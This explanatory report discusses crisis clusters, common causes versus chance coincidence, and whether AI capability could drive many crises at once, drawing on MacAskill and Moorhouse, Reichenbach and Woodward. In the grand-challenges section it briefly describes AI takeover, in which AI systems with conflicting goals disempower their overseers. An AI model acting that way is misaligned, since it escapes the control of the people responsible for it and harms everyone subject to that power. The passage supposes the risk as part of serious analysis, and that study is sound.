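# Common-cause and coincidental crisis clusters, and the case for acting on the driver

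## What a crisis cluster is and why arrival times matter

A crisis cluster is a group of crises that demand a response within the same period. The crises may coincide by chance, one may set off another, or they may all have a common cause. Some researchers think that advances in AI capability will be such a cause, bringing new weapons, new ways of seizing power and machines with a claim to rights, all within a few years.

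When crises share a cause, we can ask whether that cause makes them harder to spread out over time, and whether it gives people one thing to act on instead of the separate problems they face in a chance cluster. The answer can be yes to one question and no to the other. A solar storm can knock out satellites, radio links and power grids within hours, but nobody can do anything about the sun. A smoker can stop smoking, but the bronchitis, heart attack and cancer that smoking causes may come decades apart. The case for slowing AI development depends on both answers.

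### Crises, causes and capacity

In this report, a crisis is a situation in which someone must make a decision by a deadline, and a late or bad decision does serious harm. Even a large problem is not a crisis if it can wait indefinitely.

In a coincidental cluster, unrelated problems arrive together. A household's boiler might fail in the same week that a child breaks an arm at football and the tax office sends a demand, and mending the boiler does nothing for the arm. In a common-cause cluster, the problems share a cause, called the driver, as when a hard frost bursts a pipe, kills the car battery and closes the school. In a chain reaction, each problem causes the next, as when the car will not start, so a parent misses a shift, loses the job over it and falls behind on the rent. Real clusters are often mixtures, since the frost that killed the battery may also have cost someone a job. Scholars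 of "polycrisis" (the entanglement of several global crises) study mixtures of this kind.

A challenge arrives when it begins to require decisions, which is often before it causes any harm. When a household hears a frost warning, for example, it already has to decide whether to drain its pipes, even though none are damaged yet.

Arrival times matter because people and institutions have a limited response capacity, which is the number of challenges they can handle in a given time. Suppose $n$ challenges arrive at an even pace over $T$ years, and a government can settle $c$ of them a year. If $n/T$ is below $c$, the government can keep up. If $n/T$ is above $c$, a queue builds up, and $n - cT$ challenges are still waiting at the end of the period. For example, a government that can settle two challenges a year can easily handle twenty that arrive over fifty years. If the same twenty arrive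 over five years, ten are still waiting at the end, even though no single challenge is harder.

Whether the queue does damage depends on the deadlines. A backlog of tax returns is a nuisance, but if decisions about who may command an automated army are delayed, somebody may settle the matter by force first.

People can shorten such a queue by lengthening $T$ or raising $c$. Staggering challenges, so that they arrive one after another instead of all at once, lengthens $T$. Better-prepared institutions raise $c$. A lever is anything people can change to alter when crises arrive or how severe they are.

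### The intelligence explosion

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the philosopher William MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), describes a crisis cluster that AI would drive. Forethought, a research centre for AI strategy, published the paper in March 2025. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI that does research speeds up further progress in AI and in technology generally. In September 2026, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, together with scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that automating AI research could trigger one (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*).

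Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. AI research effort, which MacAskill and Moorhouse measure by the number of human researchers needed to make the same contribution, grows at least 25-fold a year on the trends of early 2025. They get that figure by multiplying the yearly fall in the cost of running a model of a given ability (about tenfold) by the yearly growth in the computing hardware available for running models (about 2.5-fold). While AI does only a small share of the world's research, its growth adds little to the total. Once AI does as much research as all human researchers together, which they think is likely within two decades, the total begins to grow at roughly AI's own rate.

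Researchers make the easier discoveries first, so each further advance takes more effort, and adding people who work in parallel brings diminishing returns. Accounting for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of technological progress in one decade would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade, or slightly less than double each year. They raise this requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for equipment shortages and experiments that can't be sped up. Their conservative scenario assumes that the computing power used to train models stops growing and that AI does not set off a loop of ever-faster software improvement. Even in that scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches human effort, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

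That exceeds the threshold a thousand times over, but the allowance for experiments is assumed rather than measured. If progress needs laboratory results in fixed proportion to ideas, extra thinking soon stops helping. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that progress in fields such as mathematics and computer science could raise the average enough, that simulations could replace some experiments, and that abundant cognitive labour would greatly improve the design of the rest. This reply is convincing for theoretical work, but less so for drugs, weapons and spacecraft, which somebody has to build and test. MacAskill and Moorhouse think an intelligence explosion is more likely than not this century, but allow that AI might turn out to be only as important as the personal computer or the internet.

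By the autumn of 2026 there was some evidence of the early stages. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the work properly. A doubled pace of progress at one AI company, with human researchers still in charge, is also far short of a tenfold pace across all of technology.

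### The grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse use "grand challenges" to mean developments that would force the world to make important, hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. The most familiar is AI takeover, in which systems whose goals conflict with human interests might disempower the people trying to control them. New weapons could include engineered pathogens, swarms of insect-sized drones and nuclear arsenals many times their present size. Power could concentrate in very few hands, because a dictator with an obedient automated army and civil service would no longer need human supporters, who can desert. Digital minds raise the questions of whether AI systems can suffer and what rights they should have. Space governance concerns who may claim resources beyond Earth, where a country with a brief technological lead might make its advantage permanent. Epistemic disruption is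 damage to a society's ability to work out what is true, for instance through AI-generated persuasion, though MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI's overall effect on reasoning to be positive.

Their list also includes technologies that could lock in one group's values, new competitive pressures, the sharing of enormous wealth, and developments nobody has thought of yet. Enormous wealth fits the definition above because early decisions about who owns it could be difficult to undo, even though people wouldn't usually call it a crisis.

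Many of these challenges are not about AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them with the challenges of the Industrial Revolution, most of which were not about steam engines or spinning jennies. Missile defence and the ownership of asteroids would raise hard problems even without AI, but in their account AI makes such problems arrive sooner and closer together. This makes AI capability a candidate for the driver of the cluster rather than just another member of it. Takeover and digital minds are different, since they would not arise without advanced AI.

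Space also shows that a challenge can arrive, in the sense used here, well before the technology does. Settlement of other star systems is far off on any schedule, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expected governments to make major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027. The last significant agreement stayed effectively unchanged for nearly sixty years. If the next one lasts as long, its drafters will have made decisions about an industry that does not yet exist.

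### Uneven acceleration

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate a century in a decade by imagining the years from 1925 to 2025 running ten times as fast. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Thirty newly independent states write constitutions within a year, and astronauts walk on the moon in 1929.

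Their most useful case is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The crisis lasted thirteen days. At ten times the speed, it would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. The captain of one Soviet submarine wrongly believed that war had begun, and Vasili Arkhipov, a naval officer aboard, would have had less than an hour to talk him out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within twenty-four hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". This is one participant's guess about events that did not happen, though he was in a good position to make it.

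The compression does harm only because it is uneven. If every process sped up by the same factor, history would take the same course in less time. A President Kennedy who thought, slept and telephoned ten times as fast could have done in 31 hours everything he did in the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis. But people do not live, talk or learn faster when technology speeds up. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore observe that accelerating technology amounts to slowing down whatever fails to accelerate with it. They give the equivalent example of the last century with its technology arriving on the real dates, but with everyone awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

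Institutions have their own fixed schedules. During the COVID-19 pandemic, as MacAskill and Moorhouse note, the key US meeting on emergency authorisation of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the final trial results were announced, possibly because the Food and Drug Administration must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. A fixed delay like this takes up a larger share of the total time as other steps get faster. In a hypothetical case where a vaccine takes 300 days to develop and 30 to approve, approval accounts for about a tenth of the total. If development becomes ten times as fast and approval still takes 30 days, approval accounts for half.

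In the terms of the earlier formula, an intelligence explosion would shrink $T$ while $c$ stayed roughly the same. Some of this already happens in what is called the "pacing problem", where digital technologies develop faster than the laws and social norms that govern them. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that human decision-making would struggle to keep up with rapid progress, but they don't claim that rapid progress would be worse than slow progress on the whole. They also expect it to bring very large benefits in medicine and incomes.

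How badly it would struggle depends on how fixed $c$ is. The comparison with 1925 leaves out AI advisers. Officials living through an actual intelligence explosion might have excellent ones, which could draft options, check claims and forecast consequences in minutes. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that such advice might help significantly, but expect human brains and institutional schedules to keep limiting the pace of good decisions. The vaccine example suggests why, since a better adviser can shorten the time an official needs to understand the trial data, but not a notice period fixed by law.

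AI would also speed up some technologies more than others. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress in fields that rely mostly on reasoning and simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology. They expect slower progress in fields that need expensive or slow experiments, such as particle physics and drug development. AI would therefore change the order in which challenges arrive as well as their dates. Tools for mass persuasion might come early because they need little beyond software, while asteroid mining would still require building a spacecraft and waiting for it to reach the asteroid.

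## How to tell coincidence from a shared cause or a chain reaction

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's account, AI capability would cause many challenges to arrive together. But crises that arrive together look much the same whether they share a cause, set each other off or coincide by chance. A family with a burst pipe and a dead car battery blames the frost because they felt it. The causes of wars, crashes and epidemics are harder to see, and people often think they have found a shared cause when there is none.

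### Ways for crises to coincide

*Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis* (Lawrence, Shipman and Homer-Dixon, 2024) explains crises as the product of stresses and triggers. A stress is a slow process, such as rising inequality or a warming climate, that weakens a system over years or decades. A trigger is a sudden event, such as an assassination or a large bankruptcy, that pushes the weakened system into crisis. *Understanding Polycrisis* (Mark, Holder and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bridge, where corrosion of the supports is a stress and a burst of extreme wind is a trigger. Stresses are fairly predictable because they are slow, but people can rarely predict when or where a trigger will occur.

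Lawrence and colleagues describe four pathways by which stresses, triggers and crises in one system affect another. They put shared stresses in the same pathway as stresses that act on each other. If we separate these two and add triggers that several systems share, we get six types of interaction.

Two of the six produce common-cause clusters. Systems can share a stress, as when an ageing population needs more hospital care and also leaves fewer workers to pay for it. They can also share a trigger, as when Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the sanctions that followed set off crises in both energy and food. A shared trigger starts the crises at nearly the same time, whereas a shared stress only makes each system more vulnerable, so the crises may begin years apart, each with its own trigger.

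In the other four types, something in one system acts on another:

- A stress adds to another stress. People who spend most of their income on food cannot pay for schooling, so they stay poor and food stays hard to afford.
- A stress produces a trigger elsewhere. Warming disrupts habitats and brings people into contact with unfamiliar animals, one of which passes on a virus.
- A crisis adds to the stresses or triggers of another system. The COVID-19 pandemic widened inequality, and heavy government spending in response to it set off inflation.
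- Two crises alter each other while both are under way. A war takes money and attention away from climate policy, while climate damage drives migration and fights over resources.

Links like these make a chain reaction if they run one way and mutual feedback if they run in a circle. For example, a pandemic fills the hospitals, and overwhelmed hospitals then make the pandemic worse. Feedback can also synchronise things that started out of step. Several metronomes set to the same tempo but started at different moments soon tick in unison if they stand on a board that can slide, because each one moves the board slightly and the board moves the others.

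Political leaders often call a bad year a "perfect storm". Scholars of polycrisis object that the phrase implies the crises coincided by chance. If the crises are making one another worse, governments need to deal with them together and weaken the connections between them. The objection is fair in a case like Ukraine, where it is well understood how the war affected the price of bread. But that doesn't mean the crises in every bad year are connected. Mark and colleagues report the criticism that people tend to see links between crises that are only weakly related.

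### Clusters that arise by chance

Suppose that crises are independent of one another and arrive at an average rate of one every two years, so that the average for a single year is $\lambda = 0.5$. If a crisis is equally likely to arrive at any moment, the number $N$ that arrive in a given year follows the Poisson distribution:

$$P(N=k) = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

This gives a 60.7% chance of no crisis in the year, a 30.3% chance of one and a 7.6% chance of two. The chance of three or more is whatever remains:

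$$P(N \ge 3) = 1 - e^{-0.5}\left(1 + 0.5 + 0.125\right) \approx 0.014$$

The chance of three or more crises in any given year is only 1.4%, but the chance of at least one such year in fifty is $1 - (1 - 0.0144)^{50}$, or about 52%. On average, the fifty years would include about thirty with no crisis, fifteen with one and four with two. A historian who expected a crisis every other year would find this record suspiciously uneven, even though the crises are unconnected.

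The calculation also understates how often people would notice a cluster, because it counts only calendar years. Three crises between October and the following June would seem just as alarming as three between January and September. If any twelve consecutive months count, the chance of a cluster in fifty years rises to about 80%, by a standard approximation for sliding windows. The definition of a crisis matters even more. If a looser definition doubles the rate to one a year, the chance of three or more in a calendar year rises to 8%, and the chance of at least one such year in fifty rises to 98%. After a bad year, people can easily count events that nobody would have counted in a quiet one.

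Three crises in one year are therefore weak evidence of a shared cause. Five or more in a calendar year would be stronger evidence against this model, because at the original rate the chance of even one such year in a fifty-year period is under 1%. But we couldn't tell from the count alone whether the crises were connected or had become more frequent for separate reasons.

### Reichenbach's principle

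The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed a rule for reasoning from correlations to causes in *The Direction of Time*, which appeared in 1956, after his death. Suppose that two events $A$ and $B$ happen together more often than independent events would, so that $P(A \cap B) > P(A)P(B)$, and that neither causes the other. According to Reichenbach's common cause principle, some earlier event $C$ then makes both of them more likely. And once one holds $C$ fixed, the correlation disappears:

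$$P(A \cap B \mid C) = P(A \mid C)\,P(B \mid C)$$

The same must be true when $C$ is absent. Reichenbach called this "screening off". Someone who already knows whether $C$ happened learns nothing more about $B$ by hearing whether $A$ happened.

Reichenbach's example is a touring theatre company whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights, because they eat together and sometimes share tainted food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives figures for this example. The food is tainted on 10% of nights. Each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill on those nights and a 10% chance on the others, so each is ill on 17% of nights overall. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on 2.9% of nights ($0.17^2$), but both are ill on 7.3% ($0.1 \times 0.64 + 0.9 \times 0.01$). Within each kind of night, the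 illnesses are independent. Both actors are ill on 64% of tainted nights ($0.8 \times 0.8$) and 1% of the others ($0.1 \times 0.1$). The correlation appears only when the two kinds of night are combined.

A manager who assumed independence would therefore underestimate the risk of losing both stars by a factor of 2.5. Lawrence and colleagues criticise published lists of global risks, such as the World Economic Forum's, for making the same assumption. The lists help people rank risks by likelihood and harm, but when one risk comes true, it can change the likelihood of the others.

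The theatre company also shows the limits of evidence from a single night. When both actors are ill, the chance that the food was tainted is $0.064/0.073$, or about 88%. On the other 12% of such nights, they fell ill separately, even though tainted food is a real and strong shared cause. Reichenbach's principle supports conclusions about patterns over many nights, but with global crises there may be only one cluster to examine.

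Screening off can also fail when a shared cause is real. If the actors share a damp dressing room as well as their meals, their illnesses will still be correlated on nights when the food was fine. Measuring the cause crudely can leave a correlation too. Among nights recorded only as "cold", more pipes will burst and more batteries will die on the coldest ones. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright imagines another case, a factory whose process succeeds 80% of the time, by pure chance, and releases a pollutant whenever it makes the desired chemical. When the process runs, the chemical and pollutant appear together 80% of the time, instead of the 64% that screening off requires. Clark Glymour, a critic of Cartwright, replies that nobody has ever found a factory that works this way.

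Successful screening off doesn't prove a common cause, either. The same pattern appears if $C$ causes both $A$ and $B$, if $A$ causes $C$ and $C$ causes $B$, or if the chain runs the other way. The parent whose car would not start and who lost a job over the missed shift is an example of a chain. If the employer cares only about the shift, workers who missed one because of a broken car are no more likely to lose their jobs than workers who missed one because they overslept. The missed shift then screens off the breakdown from the dismissal, even though it caused only the dismissal. Knowing the order of events would settle this case, but crises that develop over years often have no clear order.

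According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mathematicians have proved that one can always explain a correlation in a classical probability model by enlarging the model to include a hidden common cause that meets all of Reichenbach's conditions. The proof does not show that this cause exists in the world. A claim about a driver is therefore hard to test unless the driver can be measured separately from the crises.

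### Trends that rise together

Over the past few centuries, the sea has risen in Venice and bread has become dearer in Britain. In *Venetian sea levels, British bread prices* (2001), the philosopher Elliott Sober uses this pair as a counterexample to Reichenbach's principle. Any two quantities that rise steadily will be correlated, he argues, even if their causes are entirely separate. San Pedro, in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, a later reassessment of the argument, reproduces Sober's illustrative figures:

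| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venetian sea level | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 |
| British bread price | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 20 |

Sea level and bread price are both below their averages in years 1 to 4 and both above them in years 5 to 8. They are therefore above average together half the time, whereas independent events that each happened half the time would coincide only a quarter of the time. Sober considers three explanations. He rejects a hidden common cause as implausible given everything else we know, and an unrepresentative sample because a longer record would show the same pattern. He accepts the third, that the figures mix populations with different causal structures.

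Defenders of Reichenbach reply that this is the wrong kind of correlation. The principle concerns probabilities, and people usually estimate a probability from repeated independent samples, like balls drawn from an urn. Yearly sea levels are not independent samples, because each year's level is close to the last. San Pedro attributes a version of this reply to the economist Kevin Hoover, who distinguishes an association in a sample from a real correlation in the process behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a problem with this defence. An actor who is ill today is more likely to be ill tomorrow, so illnesses on successive days are not independent either, and a rule that excludes the Venice and bread example may also exclude the theatre company example.

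Two rising lines on a chart are poor evidence of a shared cause, whoever is right about the principle. Comparing yearly changes helps because it removes the steady part of each trend. In Sober's figures, the correlation is 0.99 for the levels and 0.47 for the yearly changes. With only seven changes to compare, 0.47 could easily be chance, and it depends on the one year when the sea rose faster than usual.

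Trends alone are weak evidence that AI is a driver. AI capability has grown year after year, so it correlates with everything else that has grown over the same years, including things it did not contribute to. A chart showing AI capability, cyberattacks and political polarisation all rising together would barely support the claim that AI caused the other two. Irregular movements would be better evidence. If AI capability jumped one year and stalled the next, and cyberattacks did the same a few months later, a separate cause would be less plausible.

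Scholars of polycrisis argue that climate, energy, security and the world economy are all changing radically at once, and that this is probably no coincidence. Their argument faces a similar difficulty, because Sober's example gives us reason to distrust simultaneous change as evidence of a connection. Their better evidence is the particular mechanisms they trace, such as the effect of fossil fuel emissions on the climate. Whether today's crises have a single root cause is a separate dispute.

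### Changing the suspected cause

A more direct test is to change the suspected driver and see whether the crises change too. The mercury in a barometer often falls before a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both. Tampering with the barometer will not bring rain, but changing the air pressure would alter both the reading and the weather. Hoover (1991) treats causation as this kind of control in *The causal direction between money and prices*. He tested which statistical relations between money and prices stayed stable in the United States from 1950 to 1985, and concluded that, on balance, money did not cause prices.

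If changing the suspected driver of a crisis cluster affects every crisis, the driver may be a common cause or the first step in a chain reaction. Telling these apart takes a second intervention that changes one of the crises and leaves the driver alone. In a common-cause cluster, the other crises continue as before. For example, a new car battery does not fix a burst pipe. In a chain reaction, the later crises ease but the earlier ones do not. A new battery gets a parent to work and saves their job, but saving the job some other way would not start the car. With mutual feedback, easing any one crisis helps all the others.

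It is also important to check whether the gaps between the crises change, because a shared cause may not explain their timing. De Rizzo (2021) describes the traditional account of coincidence, on which events coincide by chance when none causes another and they have no common cause. Lando's *Coincidence and Common Cause* (2017) disputes this, arguing that even the parts of a coincidence may have a common cause. Suppose a family's boiler fails in the week that a property tax bill arrives. Buying the house was a cause of both, since the family would otherwise have had neither problem, but it does not explain why they came in the same week. Likewise, acting on a driver that caused every crisis in a cluster would prevent or delay crises even if the driver did not bring them together.

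People can seldom run this test cleanly on whole societies. A year's relief may have no visible effect on a stress that built up over decades. Some damage also doesn't reverse when its cause goes away. Lawrence and colleagues give the example of a rainforest that turns to savannah as moisture declines, which is very hard to undo. If the rain came back and the trees did not, that wouldn't mean the drought had been harmless. Governments also rarely change one thing at a time. A recession might slow AI development, but it would also affect jobs, elections and military budgets, so nobody could attribute everything that followed to slower AI.

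### The crises of 2008 and 2009

In *Welcome to the world of the polycrisis*, the historian Tooze (2022) recalls that in 2008 and 2009 banks were failing, food prices had soared, Russia invaded Georgia, world trade talks broke down and swine flu spread. He doubts that the crises of recent times can be blamed on a single cause, and the bank failures, food prices, swine flu and war in Georgia support his view.

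The bank failures fit the stress-and-trigger model well. For years, financial institutions had built up opaque securities that depended on overvalued housing, and these securities also linked their balance sheets. In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, and defaults spread from one institution to the next. So the banks shared a stress and also suffered a chain reaction.

Food prices were less closely connected to the banks. Mark and colleagues cite research that found that financial stress combined with limits on oil supply and long-standing strains in food production to cause bankruptcies, higher food prices and political unrest. But food prices peaked around mid-2008, before Lehman failed, so its collapse cannot have caused the rise. The recession probably helped to end the rise, since prices fell as it deepened. Expensive oil is a more likely link, because it raises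 the cost of growing and moving food and leaves borrowers with less money for their mortgages.

Swine flu came from influenza viruses that had been circulating in pigs, and mortgage lending could not plausibly have caused it. The war in Georgia began in August 2008, over a month before Lehman failed, and grew out of territorial disputes that dated from the break-up of the Soviet Union. The high oil prices that pushed up food prices may also have enriched Russia's government and made it bolder, but such explanations are easy to make up afterwards and very hard to check.

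We can apply the intervention test to 2008 only as a thought experiment. Suppose American regulators had cracked down on risky mortgages in 2004. Many of the banks would probably have survived. Food prices would still have risen in early 2008, the flu virus would still have reached people, and the quarrel over Georgia's borders would have remained. Cheaper oil would have held down food prices and perhaps helped some borrowers, but it would not have stopped the flu. No single change would plausibly have affected all four crises. This judgement is most certain for the flu and least certain for food and banking, which shared several causes.

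Crises that coincide by chance can still make one another worse. A government in the middle of a bank rescue, for example, has less money and attention for an epidemic, because both crises draw on the same limited response capacity. Governments can weaken this link by giving health agencies their own staff and emergency funds, which would help even if nobody could have prevented the coincidence.

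| How the crises coincide | What reveals it | Where people could intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Independent causes | Clusters are no more common than chance predicts, and removing one cause affects only one crisis | Each cause separately, or response capacity |
| Shared slow stress | Several systems become easier to tip over, each with its own trigger, and easing the stress helps all of them | The stress itself, or the resilience of each system |
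| Shared trigger | Crises begin soon after one event, and ending one of them leaves the others unchanged | The trigger, if it is preventable, or else protection for each system |
| Chain reaction | Crises follow in order, and stopping an early one spares the later ones but not the reverse | The earliest crisis, or any link before the next crisis begins |
| Mutual feedback | Each crisis makes the others worse, and easing any one helps them all | Whichever part of the loop is easiest to change |
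| Mixed cluster | A change moves some of the crises and leaves others where they were | A different lever for each connected group |

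## When many problems really have one cause

Anyone who wants a common cause for several problems can find one by choosing something broad enough. The bank failures, high food prices, swine flu and war of 2008 and 2009 all had some connection with globalisation, and most modern troubles have some connection with technology. Such claims are hard to deny but of little use, because nobody knows what acting on "technology" would involve. "AI capability" could turn out to be too broad in the same way. It covers proving theorems, writing software, persuading voters and designing proteins, so people who expect AI to cause a cluster of crises may be giving one name to many causes.

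### Stability, proportionality and specificity

According to the philosopher James Woodward, $X$ causes $Y$ if, in some set of background conditions, intervening to change $X$ would change $Y$. The intervention can be hypothetical. Nobody can move the moon, but it still causes the tides, because moving it would change them. Ross (*Explanation in Biology*, 2024) thinks we have good reason to doubt a causal claim when the supposed cause is too poorly defined for us to say what the intervention would be.

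"Technology" usually fails this test. It is more like a background condition, such as a guinea pig's need for oxygen in Ross's example. The animal would die without oxygen, but changing the oxygen supply would not turn a brown coat black. Similarly, mortgage securities would not have existed in 2008 without computers, but computers do not explain why banks failed that year and not ten years earlier.

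Many causes pass the test, and Woodward compares them by three further properties:

- **Stability.** A stable cause has its effect across a wide range of background conditions. Some gene mutations cause disease whatever the patient eats and however they grew up.
- **Proportionality.** A proportional cause is neither too general nor too specific for its effect. The Brains Blog's *Proportionality and Causal Dependence* discusses a picture that weighs 32 pounds and falls because it weighs more than twenty. The exact weight is more detail than we need, but "it had some weight" is too little, since a lighter picture would have stayed up.
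- **Specificity.** This has two senses. A cause can give fine control over its effect, as a dimmer does over a lamp and an on/off switch does not. Or the relationship can be one-to-one, so that the cause has a single effect and the effect has a single cause.

Smoking is a fairly stable cause of lung cancer, since it raises the risk among men and women and in rich and poor countries. But not every smoker gets the disease. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, explain that smoking causes it only in people whose genes or earlier experiences make them susceptible.

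Smoking is also a proportional cause, although this is disputed. Different types of cigarette contain different mixtures of carcinogens. Sober argues that the carcinogens always give a better explanation than smoking does, because they cause the cancer. Ross replies that the best explanation depends on the question. A particular carcinogen may better explain one patient's tumour. But across a whole country, removing one carcinogen would prevent only a small fraction of cases, whereas persuading people to give up smoking could prevent most of them, which is why public health campaigns target smoking.

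Smoking does badly on one-to-one specificity, because it causes heart disease, bronchitis and several other cancers as well as lung cancer. This misled some epidemiologists in the 1950s. In 1958, Berkson argued that because smoking was associated with so many other diseases, it did not cause lung cancer (Blanchard 2022, *Specificity of association in epidemiology*).

Berkson was wrong, but his suspicion was partly reasonable, because a factor correlated with many different outcomes may be a proxy for a deeper cause. In Blanchard's example, women who took hormone replacement therapy had less heart disease, which suggested that the hormones protected them. They also had fewer violent deaths, which hormones could hardly have prevented. The women who took hormones were probably better off, and better-off people have fewer heart attacks and fewer violent deaths. Epidemiologists call this check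 a negative control. They look at an outcome that the suspected cause could not have produced, and if it shows the same pattern, they suspect a deeper cause.

When a cause has many effects, it is hard to change only one of them by acting on the cause. But when nearly all the effects are bad, as Woodward notes of smoking, having many effects is a reason to act on the cause. AI capability also has many effects, but a large share of them are good, so the analogy with smoking is imperfect.

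### When one number hides two causes

In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines give a way to tell a cause from a label. In their example, researchers find that people with high cholesterol get more heart disease and recommend lowering it, not knowing that total cholesterol combines LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. In the paper's invented figures, someone with a medium total has an 80% chance of heart disease if LDL is high and HDL is low, but a 10% chance if LDL is low and HDL is high. The average risk in the population is about 48%. A drug that brought everyone's total to medium could therefore raise the risk by about two thirds or cut it by about four fifths, depending on how it changed LDL and HDL.

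Spirtes and Scheines call such an intervention ambiguous. Even a randomised trial would not reveal the ambiguity, because it would give a clear result for the drug tested and no sign that another drug could bring the total to the same level but have the opposite effect.

They then change the figures so that the risk of heart disease depends only on the total. A medium total now means a 30% risk, whatever the mixture, and it no longer matters which drug the researchers use. Total cholesterol now works as a single cause of heart disease, even though it has two components. But another disease in the example depends on HDL alone, and for that disease the total is still only a label. Whether something counts as one cause can therefore depend on which effect we mean.

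### The dispute over a root cause of the polycrisis

Tooze recalls that in the 1970s people of very different politics could each blame their worries on one thing, such as late capitalism or too much economic growth. They could then imagine one sweeping solution, such as social revolution or free markets. He thought it was no longer plausible, for the crises of the fifteen years before 2022, "to point to a single cause and, by implication, a single fix". Lawrence also holds that a polycrisis has no single underlying cause, and warns that efforts to reduce one problem can easily worsen others.

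Marxist critics believe that this hides what they see as the underlying cause, capitalism. *Capitalism, complexity, and polycrisis* (Albert, 2025) sets out their argument. Capitalism requires companies to keep accumulating profits, and governments rely on the resulting growth to fund public spending and keep society stable. The pressure to grow damages the climate, widens inequality and ties economies together so closely that shocks spread between them. Governments cannot deal with these problems properly because they depend on the growth that causes them. In this view, the crises in food, energy, finance and health are all expressions of one crisis of capitalism.

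Albert agrees with Tooze that the polycrisis has no single root, since wars also come from rivalry between states with no authority above them, and racism and patriarchy are older than capitalism. But he argues that capitalism is the "ecologically dominant" driver, the one with the most overall influence on the world's social and ecological systems. He criticises Lawrence and colleagues for treating climate change, the energy transition and AI as separate stresses when capitalism underlies or shapes all of them.

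Each position implies a different response. If Tooze and Lawrence are right, governments have to work on many problems at once, and on the connections between them. Marxists would instead end society's dependence on profit and growth. Albert favors a similar approach, but he thinks political movements also need to understand how the crises interact, because the interactions limit which reforms are possible at a given time.

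Capitalism does poorly by Woodward's criteria. Its link with environmental damage is not very stable, since the Soviet Union polluted heavily without private capital. It is also too general a cause, because capitalist countries differ widely in inequality and emissions per person, which something narrower must explain. Abolishing it would be an ambiguous intervention, as the effect on the climate or the food supply would depend on what replaced it. Governments' dependence on growth, which is part of the Marxist argument, is a better candidate. It comes in degrees, and we can say what reducing it would involve, such as paying for pensions in a way that survives a long recession. But reducing that dependence would do little to stop a flu virus passing from pigs to people.

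Tooze's phrase "by implication" also overstates how closely causes and fixes are connected. A single fix can help with unrelated problems. Savings, for example, can help a household cope with both a broken boiler and an unexpected tax bill.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

AI capability would be more than a label if the abilities it covers rose and fell together. Developers measure these abilities with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its *Overview* describes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number for each model.

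A simple average would not work, because few models have taken all the same tests. Old models score near zero on hard benchmarks, and new models score near 100% on easy ones. Epoch therefore uses item response theory, which educational researchers developed to compare students who sat different exams. For a model $m$ and a benchmark $b$, the basic formula is:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

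Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. With an illustrative slope of 0.2, a model ten points above the difficulty should score 88%, and one ten points below it should score 12%. Epoch looks for the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores at once. If two models have no test in common but each shares some tests with a third, the calculation can still place all three on one scale.

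Epoch AI sets the scale's arbitrary units by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. It finds that the best available score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

The formula gives every model a single $C_m$, so the index assumes one general capability. Evidence that this is reasonable has to come from the pattern of scores across benchmarks.

### How much one factor explains

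Suppose that $k$ benchmarks all correlate with one another to the same degree, $r$. Statisticians can calculate the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models, which they call the first principal component. The share that it captures is:

$$\frac{1 + (k-1)r}{k}$$

For ten unrelated benchmarks, the share is 10%. If each pair has a correlation of 0.7, it is 73%.

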